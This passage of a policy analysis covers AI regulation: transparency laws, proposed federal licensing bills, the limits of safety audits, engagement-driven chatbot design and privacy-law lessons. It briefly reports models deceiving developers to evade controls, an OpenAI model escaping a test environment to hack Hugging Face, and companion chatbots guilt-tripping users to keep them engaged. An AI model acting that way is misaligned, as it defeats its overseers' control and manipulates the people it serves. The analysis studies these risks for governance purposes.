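The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws built on published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws do not create a licensing system.

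California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, such incidents under the state laws can include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls.

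If tests suggested that a new model could help an amateur attack a water system, a licensing authority could refuse to approve it. Under SB 53, the developer could generally release the model after disclosing the risk, unless its own framework ruled that out. A developer that makes strict promises is therefore easier to penalize than one that makes vague ones. Disclosure can still help, since courts and journalists can compare a company's conduct with its published framework.

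### The three federal bills

Three bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
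|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet federal standards, and the government can block it |
| Internal use | The July version allowed emergency orders | Approval is tied to release | Tests come before internal use too |

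The MONITOR Act is the only one of these proposals that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. As recently as June, the president had ordered only voluntary cybersecurity reviews (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version would have licensed the testers instead of the models. Each very large developer would have hired a licensed organization to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A tester that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could have suspended the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would have expired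 after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The government would have had the burden of justifying the order at a hearing.

That bill defined a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides would not have met this definition, because each death would be a separate incident. Licensing laws aimed at catastrophe can cover dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they may miss harms that happen to one person at a time.

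The SAFE AI Act would regulate development most closely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they put into building them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft adds liability for unintended actions a model takes against third parties, combining licensing-style controls with damages, much as Shavell recommended.

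Representative Sara Jacobs described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A regulator that can revise its standards should adapt faster than Congress. The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

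### Models that never leave the company

Under a law like the MONITOR Act, a company could avoid the approval process by never releasing its model. It might still use the model to write software, run parts of its business or design a more capable successor.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

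Requiring approval before release could lead companies to use more models internally, because a company whose application fails still has the model and will want some return on what it spent. Outsiders would then know less about the model than if the company had released it.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, as the SAFE AI Act would. Examination at that stage might still come too late, because the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a closed testing environment. To prevent a similar escape, a regulator would need rules on how developers isolate models during training and testing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the government suspend development, but only after finding an imminent risk.

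### What current tests can establish

A regulator's approval can only be as reliable as the tests behind it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend.

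Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, so this reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

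This review was fairly light. METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A licensing authority could demand much more, but better access doesn't always produce a clear answer. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside experts can't fully check its reasoning.

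Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

For now, a regulator that demanded proof of safety might have to refuse nearly every leading model. If it approved any model that showed no danger in tests, the public might overestimate how much assurance the licence gave. A regulator could answer narrower questions with more confidence, such as whether a thief could copy the weights or whether the safeguards withstand a determined attack. Licence conditions based on those questions seem more defensible today than a general finding that a model is safe.

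### When approval is worth the delay

The case for licensing is strongest when an accident could cause more damage than the developer could ever pay for. A regulator can act before anyone dies by making a safety program a condition of approval, even if the threat of damages would not make the program worth its cost to the developer.

The benefit has to be weighed against the cost of waiting. Let p be the chance that an unreviewed model causes a catastrophe, H the harm, and d the share of such catastrophes that a review would prevent. Let V be the value that users and the company lose for each month of delay, and t the number of months. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the review is worthwhile if

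p × d × H > V × t.

Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, and each month of delay costs $300 million. The expected harm is $1 billion. A review that would halve the chance of catastrophe justifies a delay of up to 1.7 months, while one that would cut it by only a tenth justifies up to about ten days.

Better tests therefore justify longer reviews. Regulators can also reduce the delay by testing during development, as the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators might. But experts disagree widely about p, which is one of Weil's reasons for preferring liability. Delay can also make people less safe, for example if the model would have helped defenders find flaws in their software.

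### Incumbents and scarce testers

Licensing may protect large companies from competition. If approval costs $20 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies would solve this, but any dangerous model they built could then be released without approval.

Large developers can also use their influence to weaken the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic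 said it would revise the draft. In its September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. That would help, but regulators would still depend on the companies for much of their information.

Few people have the skills to test the most advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, warns that an approval requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. It also says that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors, partly so that the public doesn't depend entirely on the government's expertise, but they worry that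 audits could turn into box-ticking.

A private tester has a conflict of interest when the developer pays it, because it has a reason to keep its customer happy. The July FRONTIER bill would have had each very large developer hire its own tester, and Congress's auditors would have reported every year on the testers' independence. Demand for testers is already rising because the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

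### Open models from abroad

An American licensing requirement would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that publishes its model's weights. When DeepSeek released R1, anyone with suitable hardware could download and run it. The government could stop cloud companies and other businesses from offering an unapproved model, but a criminal with a private copy would ignore the ban.

Licensing can still be useful while foreign open models are less capable than the best American ones, although critics conclude that it would only hold back domestic companies. If the foreign models trail by six months, refusing to approve an American model that is very good at breaking into computers could give defenders about six months to repair their systems. A government can also inspect domestic developers, including their internal models. But as the lead shrinks, a refusal gains less time, and licensing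 depends more on other countries adopting similar rules.

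## Rules on how companies earn money

A chatbot can pass every safety test a licensing authority sets and still earn its maker more money the longer people talk to it. Business-model rules address that incentive by restricting advertising, the use of personal data, or features that hold users' attention. A regulator can usually enforce these rules without proving that anyone was harmed.

### Why revenue affects design

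Suppose a subscriber pays a flat $20 a month, and each hour of chat costs the company $0.10 in computing. A design change that leads the subscriber to chat for 30 more hours a month costs the company $3. If the company also earns $0.25 an hour from advertising, the same 30 hours bring in $7.50, for a net gain of $4.50.

A company whose chatbot carries no advertising still has a reason to prolong conversations, because heavy users are more likely to renew. Suppose each renewal leads to ten more months of payments, and the company keeps $14 of each payment after computing costs. A renewal is then worth $140, so the company recovers the cost of the 30 extra hours if they raise the chance of renewal by just over 2 percentage points.

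Longer conversations also give companies more training data, which the Center for Humane Technology lists among their motives. The group doesn't estimate the data's value, but if it were worth $0.10 an hour, it would offset the full computing cost.

Let h be the number of extra hours, a the advertising revenue per hour, d the value of the data per hour and c the computing cost per hour. Let v be the value of a renewal and Δr the increase in the chance of one. The extra hours are profitable if

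h(a + d − c) + vΔr > 0.

A rule on advertising reduces only a.

### How chatbots make money now

OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had used it and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ad sales were running at $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday on November 30, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. Sales may not stay at that level after the holidays.

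Even $3 billion a year from advertising is only $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with the $240 a year that a $20-a-month subscriber pays. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay according to use, as it explains in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It says advertising helps keep a free version available, so some people could lose access if advertising were banned.

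Advertisers value some conversations more than others of the same length. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system that interprets what the user wants over several messages and auctions the advertising space. Advertisers would probably pay more to reach someone comparing mattresses than someone who is lonely at 2 a.m. Advertising may therefore push a chatbot towards conversations about shopping more than towards long ones.

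Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of advertising. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU. A rule that covered only advertisements inside a chatbot would not cover Meta's practice.

### Evidence that design changes how long people stay

The most direct evidence comes from Chai, a companion chatbot company. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a user talking. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the system sent the one that model scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70 percent longer and increased retention by more than 30 percent.

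Chai measured whether users came back, not whether they paid. But if subscription renewals rose by 30 percent, from 50 to 65 in every 100, the gain in the example would be $21 per subscriber, seven times the cost of the extra hours.

Companion apps also try to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular apps and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty. In experiments, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. They also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that depends on renewals has some reason to avoid them. One app in the study used none of these tactics.

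In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some consenting adults' personalized Facebook and Instagram feeds with posts in chronological order. Those people spent substantially less time on the platforms.

None of these studies compares otherwise similar chatbots that earn money in different ways. They show that companies can use design to hold people's attention, but not how much of that design would disappear if the companies earned money differently. When it announced its advertising plans, OpenAI said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't easily check this.

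### The EU's limits on targeted advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, bars them from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Profiling means using personal data to infer things such as a person's interests. The Act also bans advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, for users of any age. Platforms can still show a teenager an advertisement for football boots beside a football video.

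The ban reduces the incentive to hold a teenager's attention only as much as profiling increases the value of advertising, and estimates of that increase differ greatly. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) found that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioral targeting earned 52 percent less. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019) found that a publisher earned only about 4 percent more when it could use a tracking cookie. In the example, a 52 percent drop would cut the gain from 30 extra hours to $0.60, while a 4 percent drop would cut it to $1.20.

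TikTok stopped showing personalized advertisements to European teenagers in 2023, and Meta paused all advertising to them. But in February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations were addictive and broke other parts of the Act. Losing one source of revenue evidently did not lead TikTok to drop these features. It could still sell advertising that did not use profiling, and a teenager who forms a habit at 15 becomes an adult user at 18.

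The advertising rules also apply only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' information and spread it to the public. A chatbot that replies to one person in private arguably does neither in the sense the Act requires.

### Taxes on digital advertising

A tax on digital advertising would make each hour of users' attention less profitable without banning anything. Maryland, the first American state to adopt one, charges between 2.5 and 10 percent, depending on a company's worldwide revenue. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) propose a 50 percent tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year.

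The table applies these taxes and the EU's rule to the invented company. It leaves out renewals and data, and assumes that the company can't pass a tax on to advertisers.

| Rule | Advertising income per hour | Profit from 30 extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 | $4.50 |
| 10 percent tax | $0.225 | $3.75 |
| 50 percent tax | $0.125 | $0.75 |
| No profiling, if it adds little value | $0.24 | $4.20 |
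| No profiling, if it adds a lot of value | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| No advertising | $0 | −$3.00 |

A tax would have to reach 60 percent to make the extra hours unprofitable. Maryland's tax can raise money, but it is too low to change design much. Even under a complete ban on advertising, the company would gain from the extra hours if they raised the chance of renewal by 3 percentage points.

Companies may also pass much of the tax on to customers. Maryland tried to stop them from adding it to bills as a separate charge, but in August 2025 a federal appeals court held that this restriction violated the First Amendment.

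### Laws on addictive feeds

New York and California regulate the feed itself. Their laws don't depend on how a platform earns money, so they would still apply if Instagram replaced advertising with subscriptions.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, restricts feeds that a platform personalizes using information about the user or their device. Under the final rules, a platform must establish that a user is an adult or get a parent's verifiable consent before supplying such a feed. It also needs separate consent to send a minor notifications about the feed between midnight and 6 a.m. Search results and feeds of accounts the child follows can fall outside the restriction, according to FingerLakes1.com's *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). The rules are due to take effect on January 25, 2027.

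Adults will also have to prove their age to keep a personalized feed. Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* that platforms must use outside companies to check ages. One such company scans a person's face or checks where they have used an email address before.

California's law, SB 976, also requires parental consent for personalized feeds. It turns personalization off by default for minors and limits their default feed to one hour a day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). From 2027, platforms must assess whether users are minors.

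The state laws go further than the EU's advertising rule because they change what teenagers see. If teenagers respond as the adults in the Facebook and Instagram experiment did, they will spend less time on the platforms, though nobody has measured this under either law. The laws also apply to only one kind of product. They would probably cover an endless feed of AI-generated videos that users share, but not a companion chatbot, which has no feed of other people's posts to restrict.

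### Whether a personalized feed is speech

Platforms argue that the First Amendment protects their choice of which posts to show because it is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of articles. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that content moderation can be protected expression, but it did not decide whether that protection covers a feed that responds only to what users do.

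The trade group NetChoice challenged California's law as a whole and mostly lost in September 2025. EPIC, which had urged the court to reach this result, reports in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* that the federal appeals court faulted NetChoice for failing to show how the feed rules burdened the expression of the businesses they covered. The court ruled against the state's restriction on showing minors the number of likes. According to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025), the court treated this as a restriction on content and said California could have used less restrictive means, such as voluntary content filters.

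Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own challenges. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules while the case continues. He wrote that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a platform makes a value judgment when it bans self-harm videos, but only predicts that someone will watch when it recommends cat videos.

That distinction may be hard to apply. A single ranking formula can predict what a teenager will watch and also push down videos the platform considers harmful. A court would then have to decide whether one expressive element is enough to protect the whole feed.

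The companies have appealed, and civil liberties groups have raised a different objection. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that teenagers have their own right to receive recommended posts. This argument doesn't depend on whether the platform is expressing anything, so Davila's mirror comparison doesn't fully answer it.

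More lawsuits followed in November. NetChoice sued New York over the SAFE for Kids Act, arguing in part that age checks burden adults. It had already sued over a separate New York law requiring warning labels about addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label law*). Meta, TikTok and Google also asked a federal court to stop a California ban on addictive features for children that takes effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). These cases could last a long time. The Florida case behind *Moody* was still heading for trial in June 2026, five years after a judge first blocked the law, Masnick reported.

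Limits on targeted advertising could face similar trouble in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. In February 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Texas SCOPE Act's ban on targeted advertising to children.

The feed cases don't settle whether a chatbot's output is speech, because chatbots write sentences instead of ranking other people's posts. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, the judge said in 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that it is. If higher courts decide that it is, a law against particular emotional replies will be harder to defend than a limit on how long a child can use the product.

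### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would regulate the relationship between a company and its users. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2016) compares online companies to doctors and lawyers, who learn sensitive things about their clients and must not use that knowledge against them. He argues that such duties are compatible with free speech because the law already limits how professionals can use what clients tell them.

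*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes barring companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. A subscription chatbot that made users feel guilty for leaving would probably violate this duty even if it carried no advertising. The duty would also cover an AI agent that booked a $180 hotel room instead of an equally good $150 one because the more expensive hotel paid a commission, so lawmakers would not need to write a new law for hotel-booking agents.

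It is hard to decide what loyalty requires. A lonely adult may want a chatbot that talks until 3 a.m., and a court would have to decide whether providing one serves that person's interests. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, raise a deeper problem. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a platform funded by advertising profits from behavior that a loyal adviser would discourage. They worry that comparing platforms to doctors makes such a business look more trustworthy than it is and distracts from structural remedies such as antitrust enforcement.

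The idea has little track record. Senator Brian Schatz first introduced the Data Care Act, a bill to create such duties, in 2018, and Congress has not passed it.

### Bans on engagement techniques in chatbot laws

State chatbot laws are narrower and prohibit particular techniques, mostly for minors. Nebraska's law, for example, bars operators from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage more use. Washington's requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques, including a chatbot simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to end a conversation. This resembles the behavior De Freitas and colleagues found.

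These bans apply equally to advertising and subscriptions. Their weakness is that a company may never choose a specific technique. Chai's system rewarded replies that kept people talking, and no one had to specify what those replies should say. If a law bans making users feel guilty, a system trained this way might learn to use cliffhangers or flattery instead. Requiring proof of the company's intent would make such a case even harder to prove.

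A legislature could regulate the training goal, for example by forbidding companies to train chatbots for minors to maximize time or return visits. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a similar rule against making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Inspectors would need access to training records to enforce such rules. A company could still reward something that closely tracks time spent, such as user ratings.

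### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It isn't law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

The proposal would extend the substance of the Digital Services Act's advertising bans to traders in general, which should include chatbot companies. Companies would not have to collect extra data to find out which users are minors, so a company that doesn't know its users' ages could often avoid the ban covering minors. The Commission considered a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but left it out of the proposal's advertising article.

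Services would also have to let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or that foreseeably do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The word "foreseeably" matters for chatbots because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the effect. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

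*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) highlights a smaller change. EU consumer law mainly protects people's "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. The proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is also such a decision, so the law could apply to a design that takes people's time but not their money. The Commission could also add manipulative designs to a list of banned practices without new legislation, which would help the law keep up with new products.

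An off switch leaves the feature on for everyone who doesn't look for it, whereas California turns personalization off for minors unless a parent agrees. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of the digital rights group EDRi objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. Before the proposal was published, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) had argued in *Digital Fairness Act* that addictive designs predictably follow from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, companies will have good reason to make the switch hard to find, although the proposal forbids interface designs that undermine compliance.

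### Harms that don't depend on users' time

Rules on business models suit harms that grow as people spend more time with a product, such as compulsive use and emotional dependence. They may also make AI systems less likely to flatter users or reinforce their delusions, if companies tolerate this behavior because it brings users back.

These rules do very little about misuse by outsiders. A criminal might need ten minutes to clone a voice and defraud a pensioner, and the developer would earn almost nothing from that use. Banning advertising wouldn't change the developer's decision to offer the tool, and the criminal could instead use a downloaded model that earns its developer no money.

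Models sold to businesses raise different problems. An employer that pays for each résumé a model screens wants the job done quickly, and the rejected applicant isn't the customer. The developer has no financial reason to waste the applicant's time or to treat the applicant fairly. Rules on consumer advertising could lead companies to sell more to businesses, where such harms arise.

These rules also would not have stopped the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, because it was not serving advertisements or trying to keep a subscriber. Competition and investors' expectations of future earnings push companies to build such systems quickly, and no current rule on feeds or advertising reduces that pressure.

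## What privacy law shows about general and sector rules

Chatbot companies benefit from the personal data in long conversations, and governments have regulated personal data for far longer than they have regulated AI. The European Union has one general law for nearly all personal data. The US Congress has mostly passed separate laws for particular industries, sometimes after a scandal. Since then, technologies have appeared that the drafters of both kinds of law didn't foresee.

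### How the GDPR works

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 25, 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, from a medical record to the code in a cookie (a small file that lets a website recognize a browser). *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes it as an extension and refinement of a 1995 directive, which means much of its approach was more than 20 years old when it took effect.

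A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is consent, and another is "legitimate interest", which a company can claim if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the person's rights don't outweigh that purpose. The company must collect no more data than it needs and must generally let people see, correct and erase what it holds about them. National regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

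The GDPR resembles the root-cause approach because it applies to the use of personal data, whatever the product or possible harm, though it doesn't tell companies how to earn money.

### Three American laws and how they aged

Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988, after a newspaper published an article based on the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. A "video tape service provider" that knowingly discloses what a customer watched can owe $2,500 per violation, according to *Supreme Court to Hear Case Involving Video Privacy Protection Act* (Today's General Counsel, 2026).

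The law outlasted video cassettes because its definition of a provider also covers "similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal court relied on those words when it let a case against the streaming service Hulu proceed. Congress updated the law for the internet the same year, in a change known as the "Netflix Amendment", as EPIC's *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope of the Video Privacy Protection Act* (2026) recounts.

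Plaintiffs now use the law against tracking pixels, code that reports a visitor's activity to another company. Balls and Strikes' *The Supreme Court’s Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026) describes the case of Michael Salazar, who signed up for the newsletter of a college sports website owned by Paramount and watched videos there. The site had installed a Facebook pixel, and Salazar sued Paramount for sharing his information with Facebook.

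Salazar can sue only if he was a "consumer", which the law defines to include a "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider". A federal appeals court ruled against him because a newsletter isn't video. The Supreme Court heard the case in October 2026 and has not yet ruled. Ford reported in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory* (2026) that the justices seemed likely to side with Salazar, though several signaled they might limit such lawsuits.

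Even if Salazar wins, the 1988 law will cover only video. The same pixel on a page of text about cancer symptoms could reveal something far more sensitive, but the law would not apply. Companies and plaintiffs have spent five years disputing which businesses count as video providers and whether cookie data identifies anyone, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA “Consumers”* (2026).

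The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 has aged worse. Its privacy rules depend on who holds the data. They cover most doctors, hospitals and insurers, and the companies that handle data for them, but not most health apps. A hospital must protect a patient's blood test results, but if the patient copies them into a fitness app or an ordinary chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't protect that copy.

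The FTC has filled part of this gap with its general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. In 2021 it settled with Flo Health, the maker of a period-tracking app, over allegations that the company had promised to keep users' health data private and then shared it with Facebook, Google and others. The general law covered data that the health privacy law did not, but the case depended heavily on the company's broken promise, so an app that promised less would have been harder to pursue.

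The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. Congress let the FTC write the detailed rules, which helped the law keep up with new technology. The FTC extended the rules to cookies, photographs and voice recordings in 2013, and to biometric data in 2025. But the FTC can't change the age limit, so COPPA doesn't protect children who are 13 or older.

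Like several of the new chatbot laws, COPPA depends partly on what a company knows about its users' ages. It applies only if a service is directed to children or its operator actually knows that a user is under 13. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce COPPA, but individuals can't sue under it. The states included COPPA claims in their case against Meta.

### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Around that time, Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and left customers wondering who would get their fingerprints. The law looks as narrow as the video statute. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. A company must tell people in writing why it is collecting this data and get their written permission.

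Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has a much stronger enforcement provision than HIPAA or COPPA. People can sue for $1,000 if a company violates the law negligently and $5,000 if it does so intentionally or recklessly. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they don't have to prove any injury beyond the violation itself.

Facebook users in Illinois sued the company in 2015 under the state's biometric privacy law, over a feature that recognized faces in photographs and suggested names. The law excludes photographs from its definition of biometric data, and Facebook argued that this exclusion protected it. The trial judge disagreed, because software that measures a face in a photograph could still be making a scan of face geometry, which the law covers. Facebook settled for $650 million. In November 2021, nine months after the court approved the settlement, the company said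 it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people.

The law also applied to Clearview AI, which was founded nine years after the law passed. Clearview copies photographs from public websites and measures the faces in them, so a customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law. One state's law therefore changed whom the company served across the country. Since the settlement, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors, according to Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*.

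Compensating people has been harder, partly because even generous rights to sue can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. A separate group of plaintiffs sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face data Clearview held. According to Biometric Update, they argued that the cost of the lawsuit alone would bankrupt the company before trial, so they settled for a 23 percent stake in it. Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025) reported that the trial judge valued the stake at $51.75 million. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement because nobody had separately represented the people who would receive the least.

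Those rights can also lead to absurdly large claims. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose workers scanned their fingers to use its computers, estimated that it might owe about 9,500 people more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

### Breadth or enforcement

| Law | Trigger | Who can enforce it | Newer technology it reached | Main gap |
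|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Privacy Protection Act | Disclosing what a consumer watched | Individuals | Streaming, and perhaps tracking pixels | The same tracking on pages without video |
| HIPAA | Health data held by providers, insurers and their contractors | Federal regulators and state attorneys general | Electronic records | Most health apps |
| COPPA | Data from children under 13 | FTC and state attorneys general | Cookies and voice recordings | Teenagers, and services that don't know users' ages |
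| Illinois biometric law | Listed body measurements | Individuals | Face recognition from photographs | Other kinds of sensitive data |
| GDPR | Use of nearly any personal data | National regulators and individuals | Face recognition and chatbots | Companies beyond regulators' reach |

Texas's 2009 biometric law covers nearly the same data as the Illinois law, but only the state's attorney general can sue under it. Texas brought its first case under the law in 2022, against Meta, over the same kind of face recognition that Illinois users had challenged seven years earlier. Meta settled for $1.4 billion, more than twice what it paid in Illinois. The Texas law was therefore powerful once the state enforced it, and the right of Illinois users to sue mainly ensured that the Illinois law was enforced early.

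The strength of a claim depended on the law's wording as well as the right to sue. The Clearview settlement would have given each Illinois resident ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. People in those three states had sued under broader laws on privacy, misuse of a person's identity, unfair competition and computer crime. Hamilton agreed with the trial judge that these claims were "novel and untested", because none of the laws specifically targeted biometric data. The Illinois plaintiffs had a stronger claim because their law's narrow wording left less room for dispute.

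Facebook's experience in Europe supports the case for breadth. In 2012, three years before the first Illinois lawsuit, Facebook switched off its name suggestions for users throughout the EU after an audit by Ireland's data protection regulator. The regulator was applying national law based on the 1995 directive, which doesn't mention face recognition. A general law worked faster here because a regulator took an interest and Facebook had its European headquarters in Dublin.

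Clearview has no European offices. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million under the GDPR but have struggled to make it pay.

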